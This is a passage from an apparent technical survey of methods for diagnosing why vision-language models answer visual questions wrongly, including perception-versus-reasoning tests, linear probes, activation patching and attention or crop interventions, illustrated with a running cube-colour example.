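Another way to locate the problem is to replace one part of the process with a stronger model. The method that Yang and colleagues introduced in *Perception or Reasoning?*, called PARA, starts with the set F of questions that a model got wrong. To test perception, Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Luna describes the picture without knowing the question, and the original model tries again with that description. To test reasoning, the original model writes the description and the stronger model answers from it. If P and R are the sets of errors that each change corrects, then

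perceptual headroom = |P| / |F|

reasoning headroom = |R| / |F|

The same error can be in both sets, so the two figures can add up to more than 1. An error counts towards R only if the stronger model can also answer that question from the picture.

On MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical reasoning, perceptual headroom was larger than reasoning headroom for all four models tested. On MME, a general benchmark, reasoning headroom was larger for two Qwen models, but perceptual headroom was much larger for Gemma-3-27B. We therefore can't reliably tell from a benchmark's name why a particular model fails on it.

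The comparison may favour perception. Yang and colleagues took descriptions from two stronger models and let the original model try each one with and without the picture, so each error had four chances to be counted in P but only two to be counted in R. If every attempt were an independent guess among four options, four attempts would correct 68% of errors and two would correct 44%. Real attempts are neither independent nor pure guesses, but asking the original question again the same number of times would show how many errors disappear by luck.

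*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied similar tests to abstract puzzles, where a model has to find the rule linking several example pictures. The model first described each picture separately, so that a description could not reveal the rule, and then solved the puzzle using both the pictures and the descriptions. This raised GPT-4o's score on Mini-ARC, a set of small grid puzzles, from 8.05% to 20.13%. On another dataset, LLaVA-1.5 scored 34.5% with its own descriptions and 82.5% with GPT-4o's.

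Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning and assigned each error to the earliest step that went wrong. In a sample of 50 Mini-ARC puzzles, GPT-4o made 39 perception errors and 5 reasoning errors without the descriptions, and 24 perception errors and 13 reasoning errors with them. Perception errors fell by 15, but total errors fell by only 7. On some puzzles, a perception error had evidently been hiding a reasoning error. Counting only the earliest error is a reasonable way to decide what to fix first, but it overstates how many answers better perception would correct.

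### One wrong answer, several labels

These methods can disagree about a single answer, even when they all work as intended. Suppose a model says "blue" in the running example and an investigator finds the following:

- The model correctly says that the far cube is green, and boxes it when asked for green cubes.
- It answers "green" from a correct description.
- When it describes the picture without knowing the question, it lists the three objects but leaves out their arrangement.
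- When it knows the question but only has to describe the picture, it writes that a green cube is behind the ball.
- When it describes the picture and answers in the same response, it writes that a blue cube is behind the ball.

| Method | Evidence it would use | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| SQuINT's sub-questions | Colour right, main answer wrong | Reasoning failure |
| *See, Think, Use* | Boxes right, answer from text right | Seen, not used |
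| PARA | A better description helps, but a stronger model can't work out the arrangement from the original one | Recoverable through perception |
| *DISSECT* | The model's own description leads to "green" | Integration failure |
| *VRIQ* | The description next to the answer is wrong | Description failure |
| Wang and colleagues | The written reasoning first goes wrong when it places the blue cube | Perception error |

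The methods give different results because each uses a different output as evidence of what the model registered. None of these outputs directly records what happened when the model answered "blue". A report on the failure should quote the replies so that readers can apply whichever definition they prefer.

Vo and colleagues likewise warn against treating their labels as the true causes. They apply a tree of tests to questions that need outside knowledge, such as where a building in a photograph is located. If the model recognises the building but gives the wrong location, they ask again with the building's name in the question. If the model then answers correctly, they label the example an "unrecallable fact", which is close to a failure of use. Otherwise they label it an "unknown fact", a cause that doesn't arise with coloured cubes. Across four models and two datasets, unrecallable facts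 accounted for 13.0 to 21.3% of examples and unknown facts for 36.8 to 63.8%. The labels can mislead if, for example, a model recognises a bird well enough to pass the naming test but not precisely enough to retrieve the right fact about it.

### Diagnosing the answer "blue"

The table shows the replies to expect under each of the five causes. In the last column, the investigator swaps the colours of the two cubes, so the correct answer becomes "blue".

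| Cause | Boxes the far cube as green? | Which is farther away, the ball or the blue cube? | Answer from distances | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread colour | No | Unclear | Green | Blue |
| Habit | Yes | Ball | Green | Blue |
| Misjudged positions | Yes | Blue cube | Green | Green |
| Misapplied "behind" | Yes | Ball | Blue | Green |
| Misparsed question | Yes | Ball | Blue | Green |

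The swap is a good first test. If the model picked the near cube, its answer should change to "green" when that cube turns green. If it picked the far cube and misread its colour, or answered from habit, its answer should stay "blue". The swap separates the same two groups of causes as a map that highlights one cube or the other, but it doesn't rely on attention weights. Correct answers also need careful interpretation, because the two models that answer "blue" after the swap are right for the wrong reason.

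If the answer stays "blue", the boxes distinguish a misread colour from habit. Another picture, with a purple cube at the back, is a useful check. A model that relies on habit should still answer "blue", while one that only confuses green with blue should answer "purple".

If the answer changes to "green", the description with distances separates misjudged positions from the two reasoning failures. The question about which object is farther away is a second check on positions. It is unclear only for a model that misread the colour, because it could refer to either of the two blue cubes that model has registered.

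The investigator can separate a misapplied "behind" from a misparsed question by keeping the description and asking two shorter questions: "Is the green cube behind the red ball?" and "Is the red ball behind the green cube?" A model that applies the rule backwards should answer "no" and "yes". A model that applies the rule correctly but misparsed the longer question should answer "yes" and "no". Two "yes" answers would not distinguish between these causes.

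Real replies may not match any row, because a model can have two faults at once and describing the scene in text may weaken a habit that the picture triggers. The investigator should repeat the tests on several scenes, varying the colours and the wording, before settling on a cause.

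## Looking for the missing fact inside the network

Every further question starts a new run, and the model may process it differently from the question it got wrong. With an open model, an investigator can examine the activations from the run that produced "blue". A linear probe tests whether they contain the fact that the far cube is green, and activation patching tests whether the answer depends on that fact.

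### Training a probe

A linear probe is a small classifier that turns a vector of activations h into a probability:

P(green) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

To train a probe, the investigator runs the model on many scenes, saves h from the same layer each time, and labels each vector with the cube's true colour from the scene file. Training adjusts only w and b, so the model does not change. If the probe then predicts the colour correctly in new scenes, that layer contains the colour in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

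The probe tests different things depending on which token h comes from. A probe on the image tokens that cover the far cube tests whether the model encoded the cube's colour, while one on the last prompt token tests whether the colour information reached the position where the model predicts its answer.

In the earlier example where one attention map fitted three different runs, a probe on the green cube's vector would have shown in which run the model misread the colour.

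A high probe score means little without controls. Colour has to vary independently of shape, size and position in the training scenes, or the probe could infer "green" from one of those instead. A probe retrained on shuffled labels should score at chance on new scenes, and if it scores higher, the training and test scenes probably overlap. A linear classifier might get the colour of a large matte cube from raw pixels, so success in an early layer is weak evidence that the model has done anything with the colour. The investigator also has to test the probe on questions the model got wrong, since a picture that is hard for the model may be hard for the probe too.

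The study with the five-legged puma used probes to compare stages of a small model, LLaVA-OneVision-S. It had 6,594 pictures of mammals with four or five legs and used 5,598 for training and 696 for testing. At each stage, the probe received the averaged activations. The table gives the probes' accuracy, where chance is 50%.

| Stage | Whole animal | Cropped to the legs | Four or five rectangles |
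|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder's output | 95.26 | 95.98 | 99.42 |
| After conversion to image tokens | 91.24 | 93.39 | 98.41 |
| Last layer of the language model | 89.08 | 95.40 | 100.00 |
| The model's own answer | 49.71 | 41.95 | 65.52 |

The study concludes that the language model's memorised knowledge overrides what the encoder detected. The model answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals, which fits that explanation. But rectangles have no usual number to memorise, and the model still got only 65.52% of those right, while a probe on its last layer got all of them. Part of the gap must therefore have another cause. The probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples of this exact distinction, which may have helped it as much as having no memorised answer did.

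### A readable fact may go unused

A probe can use any direction in the activations, and the later layers may use a different one. Suppose the activation vector h is (3, 0), the probe has learned the weights w = (1, 0), and the later layers compute the score for "green" from the second number alone. The probe detects green with high confidence, but changing the 3 to −3 would not change the answer.

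*Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski, 2026) adds that a probe can't show whether the information came from the picture or from language habits. A probe could detect "yellow" in a model's activations just because the question contains the word "banana".

This makes a failure of use harder to define. Veikherman and colleagues attributed most errors to such failures because their classifiers could extract the right facts from the image tokens. But if the language model couldn't use the facts in that form, it is debatable whether it had registered them at all.

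*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest search for readable but unused facts. The researchers showed ten vision-language models 493 pictures of everyday things in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana, and asked what colour each thing was. They counted an answer as correct if the last layer gave the colour in the picture a higher score than the usual colour. The seven smaller models were correct for 58 to 96% of the pictures.

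About a tenth of the way through the network, the probes for these seven models had AUROCs between 0.865 and 1.000. Their average confidence was almost the same whether the model went on to answer correctly or not. In LLaVA-1.5-7B it was 0.653 for correct answers and 0.650 for wrong ones, and the largest gap in any of the models was 0.022. If the wrong answers came from weakly encoded colours, the probes should have been less confident when the model answered wrongly.

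This is good evidence against a simple perception failure in most of the models, but not all. For LLaVA-NeXT the two figures were 0.517 and 0.521, so the probe was nearly undecided in both groups. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also concede that their probes may have detected something that merely accompanies the colour, such as traces of the recolouring.

They also found that, across the seven models, the gap between the two colours' scores in the last layer correlated strongly (0.847) with the success rate. This finding is close to circular, because success was defined by the sign of that gap.

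### Copying an activation from one run to another

Activation patching needs two inputs that differ in one respect and lead the model to different answers. For the cubes, the clean run could use the scene with the green cube behind the ball, and the altered run could pair the same question with a copy of the scene in which the cubes' colours are swapped. The investigator saves one activation from the clean run, such as the output of one attention head, then repeats the altered run with the saved activation in place of the corresponding one. The later layers then compute their outputs using the saved activation.

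The usual measure is the difference D between the scores of the two answers:

D = score of the clean run's answer − score of the altered run's answer

recovery = (D_patched − D_altered) / (D_clean − D_altered)

A recovery of 1 means the copied activation fully restored the clean run's preference, and 0 means it had no effect. The scores in this table are invented.

| Run | "Green" | "Blue" | D | Recovery |
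|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 | 5 | 3 | |
| Altered | 4 | 9 | −5 | |
| Altered, with head A from the clean run | 6 | 7 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Altered, with head B from the clean run | 4 | 9 | −5 | 0 |
| Altered, with head C from the clean run | 3 | 10 | −7 | −0.25 |

Copying head A's output closes half the gap, but the model still answers "blue", so counting only changed answers would miss this head. Copying head B's output makes no difference, although a probe might be able to extract the colour from that head. Copying head C's output pushes the model further towards "blue".

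### Which heads handle "behind"

Stöhr and colleagues applied this to spatial relations in three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. They used pairs of pictures in which two objects swap places, including 300 pairs per relation that they rendered with CLEVR's software. Both pictures in a pair had the same question, such as whether one object is in front of or behind the other. They copied the output of one head at a time, at every token position.

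No single head in the image encoder had much effect. Recovery was at most 0.025 in Ministral3-3B and InternVL3.5-4B and 0.05 in Gemma3-4B, excluding the questions about depth, on which Gemma was guessing. Copying the encoder's whole output gave a recovery of 0.98 to 1.0, as expected, because the question is the same in both runs and copying the whole output amounts to swapping the picture. But the head-by-head results would be misleading on their own, because the encoder does pass on the objects' positions, spread so widely that no single head seems to matter.

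In the language model, by contrast, a few heads in the middle and late layers had a large effect. Replacing the outputs of just 7 of Ministral's 832 heads with their averages typically removed over 90% of the score difference between the two answers. For Gemma it took 1 of 272 heads, and for InternVL 12 of 1,152. But these heads are not enough on their own. When Stöhr and colleagues kept a chosen set of heads and replaced the outputs of the rest with their averages, they had to keep at least 71% of a model's heads to retain half of the score difference.

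These results come only from pairs where the model answered correctly for both pictures, because a wrong answer in the clean run leaves no correct behaviour to restore. They show how the models succeed, but the reason for a failure could lie elsewhere.

A further experiment is more relevant to errors. Stöhr and colleagues strengthened the signal that the important heads already carried:

new h = h + α ((h − μ) · v) v

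Here μ is the head's average output, v is the direction that separates opposite answers such as "front" and "back", and α is 2.75. Average accuracy rose by 1.4 percentage points for InternVL, 6.5 for Ministral and 7.9 for Gemma, and strengthening the same number of random heads did not reproduce these gains. The formula can only strengthen a signal that is already there, so in many of the corrected errors the heads probably carried the right relation too weakly. Gemma gained nothing on the front-or-behind questions, as we would expect if it had no signal to strengthen.

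### Bananas and strawberries

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also used patching on nine models, testing each with 100 of their recoloured pictures. They ran a model on the blue banana, then replaced its activations in one layer with those from a run on a photograph of a yellow banana. Replacing the activations of all tokens changed 60 to 84% of the answers from the colour in the picture to the usual one. Replacing only the image tokens' activations changed 51 to 84%, and replacing only the text tokens' activations changed at most 2%.

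They take this as causal evidence that the layer determines whether the answer comes from the picture or from prior knowledge. But the donor run, which supplies the activations, used a picture of a yellow banana. The model may answer "yellow" after receiving its image tokens because that is the colour in the donor picture. They also stress that no answer changed from "yellow" to "blue", but the donor picture contained no blue that could have caused such a change. The experiment shows that the image tokens still carry the colour at that depth, but not why a model that has registered blue sometimes says "yellow".

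Their attempt to correct the errors also does not quite fit their conclusion. They took the average difference in activations between recoloured and ordinary pictures and added it to InternVL2's activations. This raised accuracy by 3.4 points at layer 3, but by only 0.3 at layer 26, where the picture's colour had overtaken the usual one. If the early layers already encoded the picture's colour strongly enough, it is a little surprising that strengthening it there helped most.

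Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, avoid the donor problem by changing the question and keeping the picture. They showed models a picture of a blue strawberry and asked either what colour this strawberry is or what colour strawberries usually are. Both runs use the same picture, so copying activations between them can't bring in a colour from another picture.

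Patching identified 8 to 24 heads per model that strongly influenced which colour the model gave. Lietzow and colleagues then set these heads' outputs to zero at the last token. This changed 68 to 96% of the answers to the "usually" question, but only 0.8 to 7.5% of the answers about the picture. The models therefore rely on these few heads to give the usual colour, but not to report the visible one. Zeroing can disrupt a model by producing activations it never normally has, which is why Stöhr and colleagues used averages instead. However, general disruption should have damaged both kinds of answer.

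In the running example, an investigator could test whether habit produced the answer "blue" by silencing such heads and seeing whether the model switches to "green". The model might still answer "blue" even if habit is the cause, because Lietzow and colleagues found the heads using questions that ask for the usual colour, and habit may act through other heads when the question is about the picture. They also used only the pictures for which the model answered both questions correctly, which were 73 to 212 out of 467, depending on the model.

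An attention map could easily fail to show this mechanism. In the Qwen and LLaVA-NeXT models, the share of attention that the important heads gave to the image rose by 0.19 to 0.24 on average when the question was about the image. In the PaliGemma models, the share hardly changed, even though the answer did. Those heads passed on different content while giving the image about the same share of attention.

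The two studies seem to disagree about the last token. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues changed only 0 to 1% of answers by patching it and concluded that the method doesn't suit vision-language models. Lietzow and colleagues also patched only the last token, but changed more than half of the answers when they patched it in the later layers. The depth of the patch probably explains most of the difference. After an early patch, later layers can still retrieve the original colour from the image tokens. Once they have done so, the last token determines the answer.

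### A null result and its donors

Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, reports the strongest evidence that information can be readable inside a model without affecting its answer. The study examined 200 errors from each of three models on POPE, which asks whether an object is present in an image. It used the logit lens rather than a trained probe. The logit lens feeds a middle layer's activations straight into the model's own output layer to see which answer they favour. In 68.5 to 91.0% of the errors, at least one middle layer favoured the correct answer.

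A middle layer favoured "yes" in all 148 cases where LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered "no", but favoured "no" in only about one of the 52 cases where it wrongly answered "yes". The middle layers may have detected the object, but they would produce the same pattern if they leaned towards "yes" whatever the picture showed. Running the lens on questions the model correctly answered with "no" would help to settle this.

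Zhang then copied activations into the failed runs from other questions that the model had answered correctly. These donor questions all had the opposite correct answer to the failed question, because if both correct answers were "yes", a changed answer may mean only that the patch copied over the donor's "yes". Patching whole layers at a single token position corrected 0 of 50 errors in LLaVA-1.5, 0 of 44 in Qwen2.5-VL and at most 1 of 50 in InternVL3.

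The precaution solves one problem but creates another. When the model has wrongly said "no", the correct answer is "yes", so a donor with the opposite correct answer is one where the model rightly said "no". The donor's activations favour the same "no", so there is little reason to expect them to correct the mistake. The null result therefore can't show that the "yes" signal in the middle layers had no effect on the answer. A better test would be to remove that signal and measure whether the model becomes more confident in "no".

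The head-by-head results also need some caution. Zhang reports no corrections in 12,600 patched runs of Qwen2.5-VL, but the stated numbers of layers, positions, heads and pairs multiply to 100,800 runs. Patching one head in InternVL3 did correct 13 of 50 errors, and 16 of 50 in a second sample. Replacing that head's output with random numbers of the same overall size corrected 7 of the second 50, so part of the effect may come from simply disturbing the head.

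In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (May 2026), Liu, Zhong and colleagues found components that do influence errors on the same benchmark. They added noise to the image tokens until five models were guessing, then restored one component at a time from the clean run. Restoring some components pushed the model towards the truth when its original answer was correct, but towards the hallucinated object when it wasn't. Much of this reversal follows from the design, since restoring part of the clean run should generally move the model back towards its original answer, right or wrong.

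The intervention by Liu and colleagues is more persuasive. They turned down a group of components that were more active during hallucinations, which cut hallucinations by 40 to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. Turning down random components gave no such benefit. In LLaVA-1.6, hallucinations fell from 5.0% to 3.0% with no loss of accuracy. If accuracy stayed exactly the same, the model must have missed more objects that were present, so part of the improvement could come from the model answering "no" more often overall.

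The intervention and Zhang's null result are compatible, because turning down many components together can have an effect that replacing one activation doesn't. Neither study applies closely to a question about the colour of a cube. In three of the five models, the components that Liu and colleagues identified had little effect on errors about attributes.

### Choosing a donor for the cubes

Colour questions allow a better donor than yes-or-no questions because they have more than two possible answers. Suppose the model has wrongly answered "blue" in the original scene. The investigator finds another scene, with a purple cube behind the ball and a yellow one in front, where the model correctly answers "purple". The investigator then copies the last token's activation from that run into the failed one, layer by layer.

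| Answer after patching | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| "Purple" | The patch transplanted the donor's answer |
| "Green" | The patch transplanted the choice of the far cube, and the failed run had its colour available |
| "Blue" | The layer is too early or too late, the model misread the colour, or habit still decides the answer |

"Green" would be the most useful result. None of the donor's cubes is green, so that answer would count strongly against a misread colour. If the answer were "blue", a colour probe on the far cube's image tokens could help to interpret it. If the probe also returned blue, and was reliable on similar scenes, a misread colour would be the most likely cause.

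Copying the far cube's image tokens instead would test whether the answer depends on that cube. In models where the image comes before the question, these tokens can't contain an answer to it, so a change to "purple" would mean the model had used the cube's colour. The two scenes need matching layouts, or the copied tokens would replace those of the wrong object.

These methods are much easier to use with CLEVR than with photographs. CLEVR's scene file supplies the labels for a probe, and the investigator can render a donor image that differs in only one way. For a single failed photograph, someone would have to label many similar pictures and make a matching donor by editing. Most of the models in these patching experiments had between 3 and 14 billion parameters. The largest, Qwen2-VL-72B, still preferred the usual colour for 4% of the recoloured pictures.

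## Changing where the model looks

If a model answered "blue" because it looked in the wrong place, directing it to the right place should change the answer to "green". An investigator can test this by retraining the model, replacing its attention weights or editing the picture. If the answer stays wrong, where the model looked was probably not the problem, or not the only one. A corrected answer is harder to interpret, because most ways of redirecting a model also change something else.

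If cropping an image corrects the model's answer, the model could have been looking elsewhere before, or it could have been looking at the object all along without enough detail to identify it. When LLaVA-1.5 shrinks a photograph from 2,016 pixels across to 336, an object 60 pixels wide shrinks to 10 pixels, less than the width of one of the model's 14-pixel patches. If the model also receives a crop 504 pixels across, shrunk to the same 336 pixels, the object is 40 pixels wide there and spans about three patches.

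| Intervention | Directs the model to the evidence | Adds detail |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the attention weights | Yes | No |
| Darkening or blurring the background | Yes | No |
| Supplying an enlarged crop | Yes | Yes |
| Using more tokens for the whole image | No | Yes |

Giving a model more image detail can greatly improve its accuracy, even without guiding where it looks. Ding and colleagues improved Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on V\* just by allowing more image tokens.

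An intervention can also correct answers for reasons unrelated to the image. Researchers therefore need a control that directs the model to an irrelevant region. Early studies lacked this control, and adding it later changed the conclusion.

### Where people look

For *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (2016), Das, Agrawal and colleagues collected nearly 60,000 maps of the image regions people use to answer questions. They showed crowd workers a blurred photograph, a question and its answer, and asked them to sharpen just enough of the photograph for someone else to answer. Other people who saw only the partly sharpened pictures got 78.7% of the questions right, compared with 80.0% for people who saw the originals. The sharpened regions were therefore nearly sufficient for people to answer the questions, although a model could still reach the right answer from other evidence.

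The attention maps of VQA models matched the human maps poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.25 for the stacked attention network and 0.26 for the most accurate model tested. Two people's maps of the same question correlated at 0.62. A program that predicts where people look when they have no question to answer did better than either model, at 0.50. Much of its advantage came from favouring the middle of the picture, where people tend to look and where the subject of a question often is. When Das and colleagues kept only the human maps that did not favour the centre, the program's correlation fell to −0.06 and the best model's to 0.11.

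### Training models to look there

These maps suggested repairing the model by training it to rely on the regions that people had marked. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Taking a HINT* with UpDn, a model that runs an object detector first and then spreads its attention over the detected objects. If people rank object A above object B but the gradient of the correct answer's score ranks B above A, the HINT method adds the difference between the two gradients to the training penalty.

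The main test was VQA-CP, a rearranged version of the VQA dataset in which the most common answers differ between training and testing. For example, the most common answer to "What sport" questions might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test, so a model that relies on common training answers does badly. HINT raised UpDn's accuracy from 39.49% to 46.73%, using human maps for only 6% of the data.

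Training the attention weights themselves to match the human maps had no such effect, and accuracy was 39.37%. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that the layers after attention do not have to use its output. They also masked one object at a time and ranked the objects by how much masking each one changed the answer's score. This ranking had a correlation of 0.48 with gradients but only 0.10 with attention.

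*Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) reports that a model could focus on the right object and still give the wrong answer. In one example, the model focused on a banana but answered "hot dog" when asked what a man was eating. The paper's method, SCR, finds the object that most influences the right answer and penalises the model if a wrong answer is more sensitive to that object than the right answer is. Accuracy on VQA-CP rose from 39.7% to 49.5%.

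Before this training, on 35.5% of all test questions, UpDn gave a wrong answer that was more sensitive to the key object than the right answer was. UpDn scored 39.7%, so it was completely wrong on at most 60.3% of the questions, and at least 59% of those errors fit this pattern. If the gradients are reliable, the model was already using the key object in most of its errors, and directing it to that object would not have helped.

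The gains were also suspiciously uneven. HINT raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 45.21% to 67.27%, but accuracy on number questions fell slightly, and accuracy on questions with other kinds of answers, such as colours or animals, rose only from 42.98% to 45.88%. Looking at the right parts of the image should have helped with those questions too. We would expect a large gain on yes-or-no questions if the model had mainly lost a habit of answering "yes" or "no" to certain kinds of question.

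### The same gains from random regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran the missing control by retraining UpDn with HINT and SCR, using irrelevant or random regions in place of the human-marked ones. The table shows accuracy on VQA-CP, where UpDn scored 40.1% without either method.

| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
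| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, new in every pass through the data | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The improvement therefore did not depend on which regions the training favoured. Shrestha and colleagues then dropped the regions and added a penalty that pushes the scores of all answers, including the right one, towards zero. Using this penalty on 1% of the training data raised accuracy to 48.9%.

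They argue that all these methods make the model fit its training data less closely, so it relies less on the usual answers. With HINT, accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9%. Relying less on the usual answers helps when those answers change, but not when they stay the same. On the ordinary VQA dataset, HINT lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

In models trained with relevant regions, a relevant object was more often the strongest influence on a correct answer, but this was still true of only 29.76% of correct answers with HINT and 19.78% with SCR. So training with relevant regions can improve a model's gradient maps without making its answers more accurate than training with random regions would.

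### A reply about missing evidence

In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) argue that such experiments did not test these methods fairly. UpDn receives a list of features from an object detector, and a detected region can overlap a cow without its features encoding a cow. In their experiments on GQA, only 30% of the training questions came with all the visual facts needed to answer them. For the rest, a model could focus on the right region and still lack the necessary evidence.

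Reich and Schultz corrected the features in the training data and tested the models on questions whose features were complete. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to UpDn's accuracy when the usual answers differed between training and testing. VisFIS is a later method that combines several training penalties.

| Method | Original features, all test questions | Corrected training features, complete test questions |
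|---|---|---|
| Matching attention weights | −0.9 | +3.6 |
| HINT | −1.4 | +1.6 |
| SCR | −0.3 | +1.8 |
| VisFIS | +0.9 | +6.3 |

Some of these gains probably come from looking at more relevant objects. When Reich and Schultz marked objects as relevant by location alone, on average more than half of those objects were irrelevant. The gain from VisFIS then fell from 6.3 to 3.9 points, and the gain from matching attention weights fell from 3.6 to about 1.5. The gains from HINT and SCR fell by less than a point, so they depended less on choosing the right objects. Using random regions with the corrected features would be a more direct control.

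Accuracy is an indirect measure of whether training has changed what a model relies on. *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (2023) proposes asking each question three times: with all the detected objects, with only the relevant ones, and with only the irrelevant ones. An answer counts as well grounded if it stays the same when the model gets only the relevant objects and changes when it gets only the irrelevant ones. The answer doesn't have to be correct, so investigators can also test wrong answers this way.

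### Replacing the attention weights

Unlike retraining, which changes the whole model, replacing the attention weights leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In *Attention in Reasoning*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) replaced the attention weights in a trained UpDn model. Random weights lowered its accuracy by 7.39%, and weights placed on the objects each question required raised it by 8.00%.

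Chen and colleagues describe these results as lower and upper bounds, but neither bound is strict. Random weights still place some attention on the evidence, so a map concentrated on the wrong object could reduce performance further. Performance with correct attention might also improve after further training, because the later layers had learned to work with the model's own attention.

The gain from correct attention also leaves many errors unexplained. UpDn scored 51.31% on one of GQA's test sets. If it started from about the same level here, and the 8.00% means percentage points, about 41% of the answers were still wrong with correct attention. Correcting the attention would have removed a net of only about one error in six.

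Chen and colleagues give two examples of models failing despite reasonable attention. Both come from two models they had trained to attend better, not from the replacement experiment. In one example, the question involved both some people and a van, and each model attended to only one of them, so the error was still partly about where they looked. In the other, the models attended to a policeman but failed to recognise him, which is a perception failure.

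Their results for different types of step also suggest that recognition is a common problem. They scored attention by how many standard deviations its average inside the relevant object's box was above the average for the whole image. UpDn's attention was most accurate on `query` steps, which ask for an attribute such as a colour. It scored 3.24 on these and no more than 2.24 on any other type. Yet its answers were worst on questions with `query` steps, at 0.29, compared with at least 0.48 for the other types. Part of this gap must come from the format, since a question about colour has many possible answers and many of the others are yes-or-no questions.

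### When the model's own map guides the repair

Most current methods edit the image instead of the weights. ViCrop, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the model's attention or gradients to choose a region, then gives the model an enlarged crop of that region with the full image. If the crop corrects the answer, the map must usually have highlighted the evidence already. The correction is therefore evidence against misplaced attention as the cause of the error, and suggests that the model lacked detail or failed to use the evidence. This argument is weaker if the map includes a generic-prompt correction, because the corrected map can highlight the evidence even when most of the raw attention was elsewhere.

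Highlighting avoids the problem of added detail. In their study of models that attend to the evidence but answer wrongly, Liu and colleagues kept the image at the same size and darkened the areas that received little attention:

new pixel = (0.5 + 0.5 × map brightness) × old pixel

Pixels keep their full value where the map's brightness is 1 and lose half of it where the brightness is 0. Across eight models and four datasets about text in images, this dimming raised the share of exactly correct answers by an average of 5.67 percentage points. The four Qwen and Gemma models, which used their own maps, gained 4.6 to 6.5 points. The other four models' gains are less informative here because their maps came from a different model.

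The prompt changed along with the picture. The models were now instructed to use only words from the picture, especially from the highlighted region, which is useful when the answer is text in the image. Liu and colleagues also tested a prompt with just an instruction to focus on the relevant evidence. It made little difference to exact matches, but it didn't include the instruction to use words from the picture.

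One comparison by Liu and colleagues comes close to a control with random highlighting. VAR, a rival method, masks the image according to attention in the last layer. In Gemma-3-4B, VAR's maps were barely better than chance at locating the evidence, with an AUROC of 0.512, compared with 0.800 for Liu and colleagues' maps.

| Gemma-3-4B | AUROC of the map | Gain in exact answers | Gain in word overlap |
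|---|---|---|---|
| VAR | 0.512 | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| Highlighting by Liu and colleagues | 0.800 | 4.6 | 7.3 |

Accurate maps seem to account for most of the gain in exact answers. But most of the gain in word overlap, a score that gives credit for partly correct answers, appeared even when the map was almost useless.

### What perfect crops leave uncorrected

In November 2026, Cao and colleagues compared crops their method chose automatically with crops around the targets people had marked in V\*. In both conditions, Qwen3-VL-4B received the full image and the same number of crops and image tokens. Any difference in accuracy should therefore come from what the crops showed, although a tighter crop can still give the target more detail. Accuracy was 84.82% with the automatic crops and 88.48% with the annotated ones, a difference of seven questions out of 191.

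The order of the answer options can also change this model's answers, so the researchers ran each question with the options in every possible order and combined the scores each option received. With the annotated crops, this pooling raised accuracy from 88.48% to 91.62%.

The published counts let us work out where the errors were. The table separates the 54 spatial questions for which people had marked both objects from all the others. The errors without crops come from a separate run, which may have used slightly different settings.

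| Errors by Qwen3-VL-4B | No crops | Annotated crops | Annotated crops and pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial questions with both objects marked (54) | 15 | 16 | 11 |
| All other questions (137) | 20 | 6 | 5 |
| Total (191) | 35 | 22 | 16 |

Perfect crops removed most of the errors on the non-spatial questions, which are mainly about the attributes of a single object, but produced no net reduction in errors on the spatial questions. This makes sense because separate close-ups of two objects show what they are but not how they are arranged, so the model still has to get the arrangement from the full image. If cropping didn't change the answer to a question like the one about the cube behind the red ball, the model could have either misjudged the objects' positions or misapplied "behind".

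Pooling corrected seven of the 22 errors that remained with annotated crops and introduced one new error. The images were the same in every run, so a bad crop or missing detail can't fully explain those seven errors. The model had enough information to favor the right answer, but the order of the options led it to choose a wrong one. The errors are therefore closer to failures to use that information, although with only eight changed results, chance could explain the improvement (p = 0.07).

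Pooling also raised accuracy without any crops, from 81.68% to 85.86%, slightly above the 84.82% the model scored with automatic crops and a single order of options. A gain of a few points after cropping therefore doesn't show that looking in the wrong place was a major cause of the errors.

The 16 errors that remained after both repairs are not necessarily reasoning failures. A crop makes the evidence easier to see, but the model can still attend to something else in the full image or misread the target in the close-up. To find out what happened in these cases, an investigator would need to examine the maps over the crops and ask the model further questions about individual facts.

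### Blurring everything else

Cao and colleagues also tried to direct the model to the target without enlarging it. For the 115 questions about attributes, they blurred everything in the picture except the target and the area just around it. Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy rose from 86.96% to 93.91%, or 100 correct answers to 108. Their p-value of 0.057 corresponds to 11 corrected answers and 3 new errors. The model originally made 15 errors on these questions, so correcting most of them did not require enlarging the target.

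This is the best evidence in these tests that something other than missing detail caused the errors, but it doesn't show that the model looked in the wrong place. In most of its errors on V\*, its attention covered the target in at least one layer. The background may instead have competed with the target after the model found it, or mixed with the target's features in the image encoder. Blurring the background would help in all three cases. Some of the 11 corrections may also have occurred because wrong answers change easily when anything in a picture changes. Keeping an irrelevant object sharp along with the target would show how much the improvement depends on the target being the only sharp region.

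When the model also received a close-up of the target, blurring the background corrected only one more answer, raising accuracy from 97.39% to 98.26%. The close-ups had already corrected most of the errors that blurring could correct. A crop can therefore work partly by removing the background, so a correct answer after cropping doesn't prove that the model had lacked detail.

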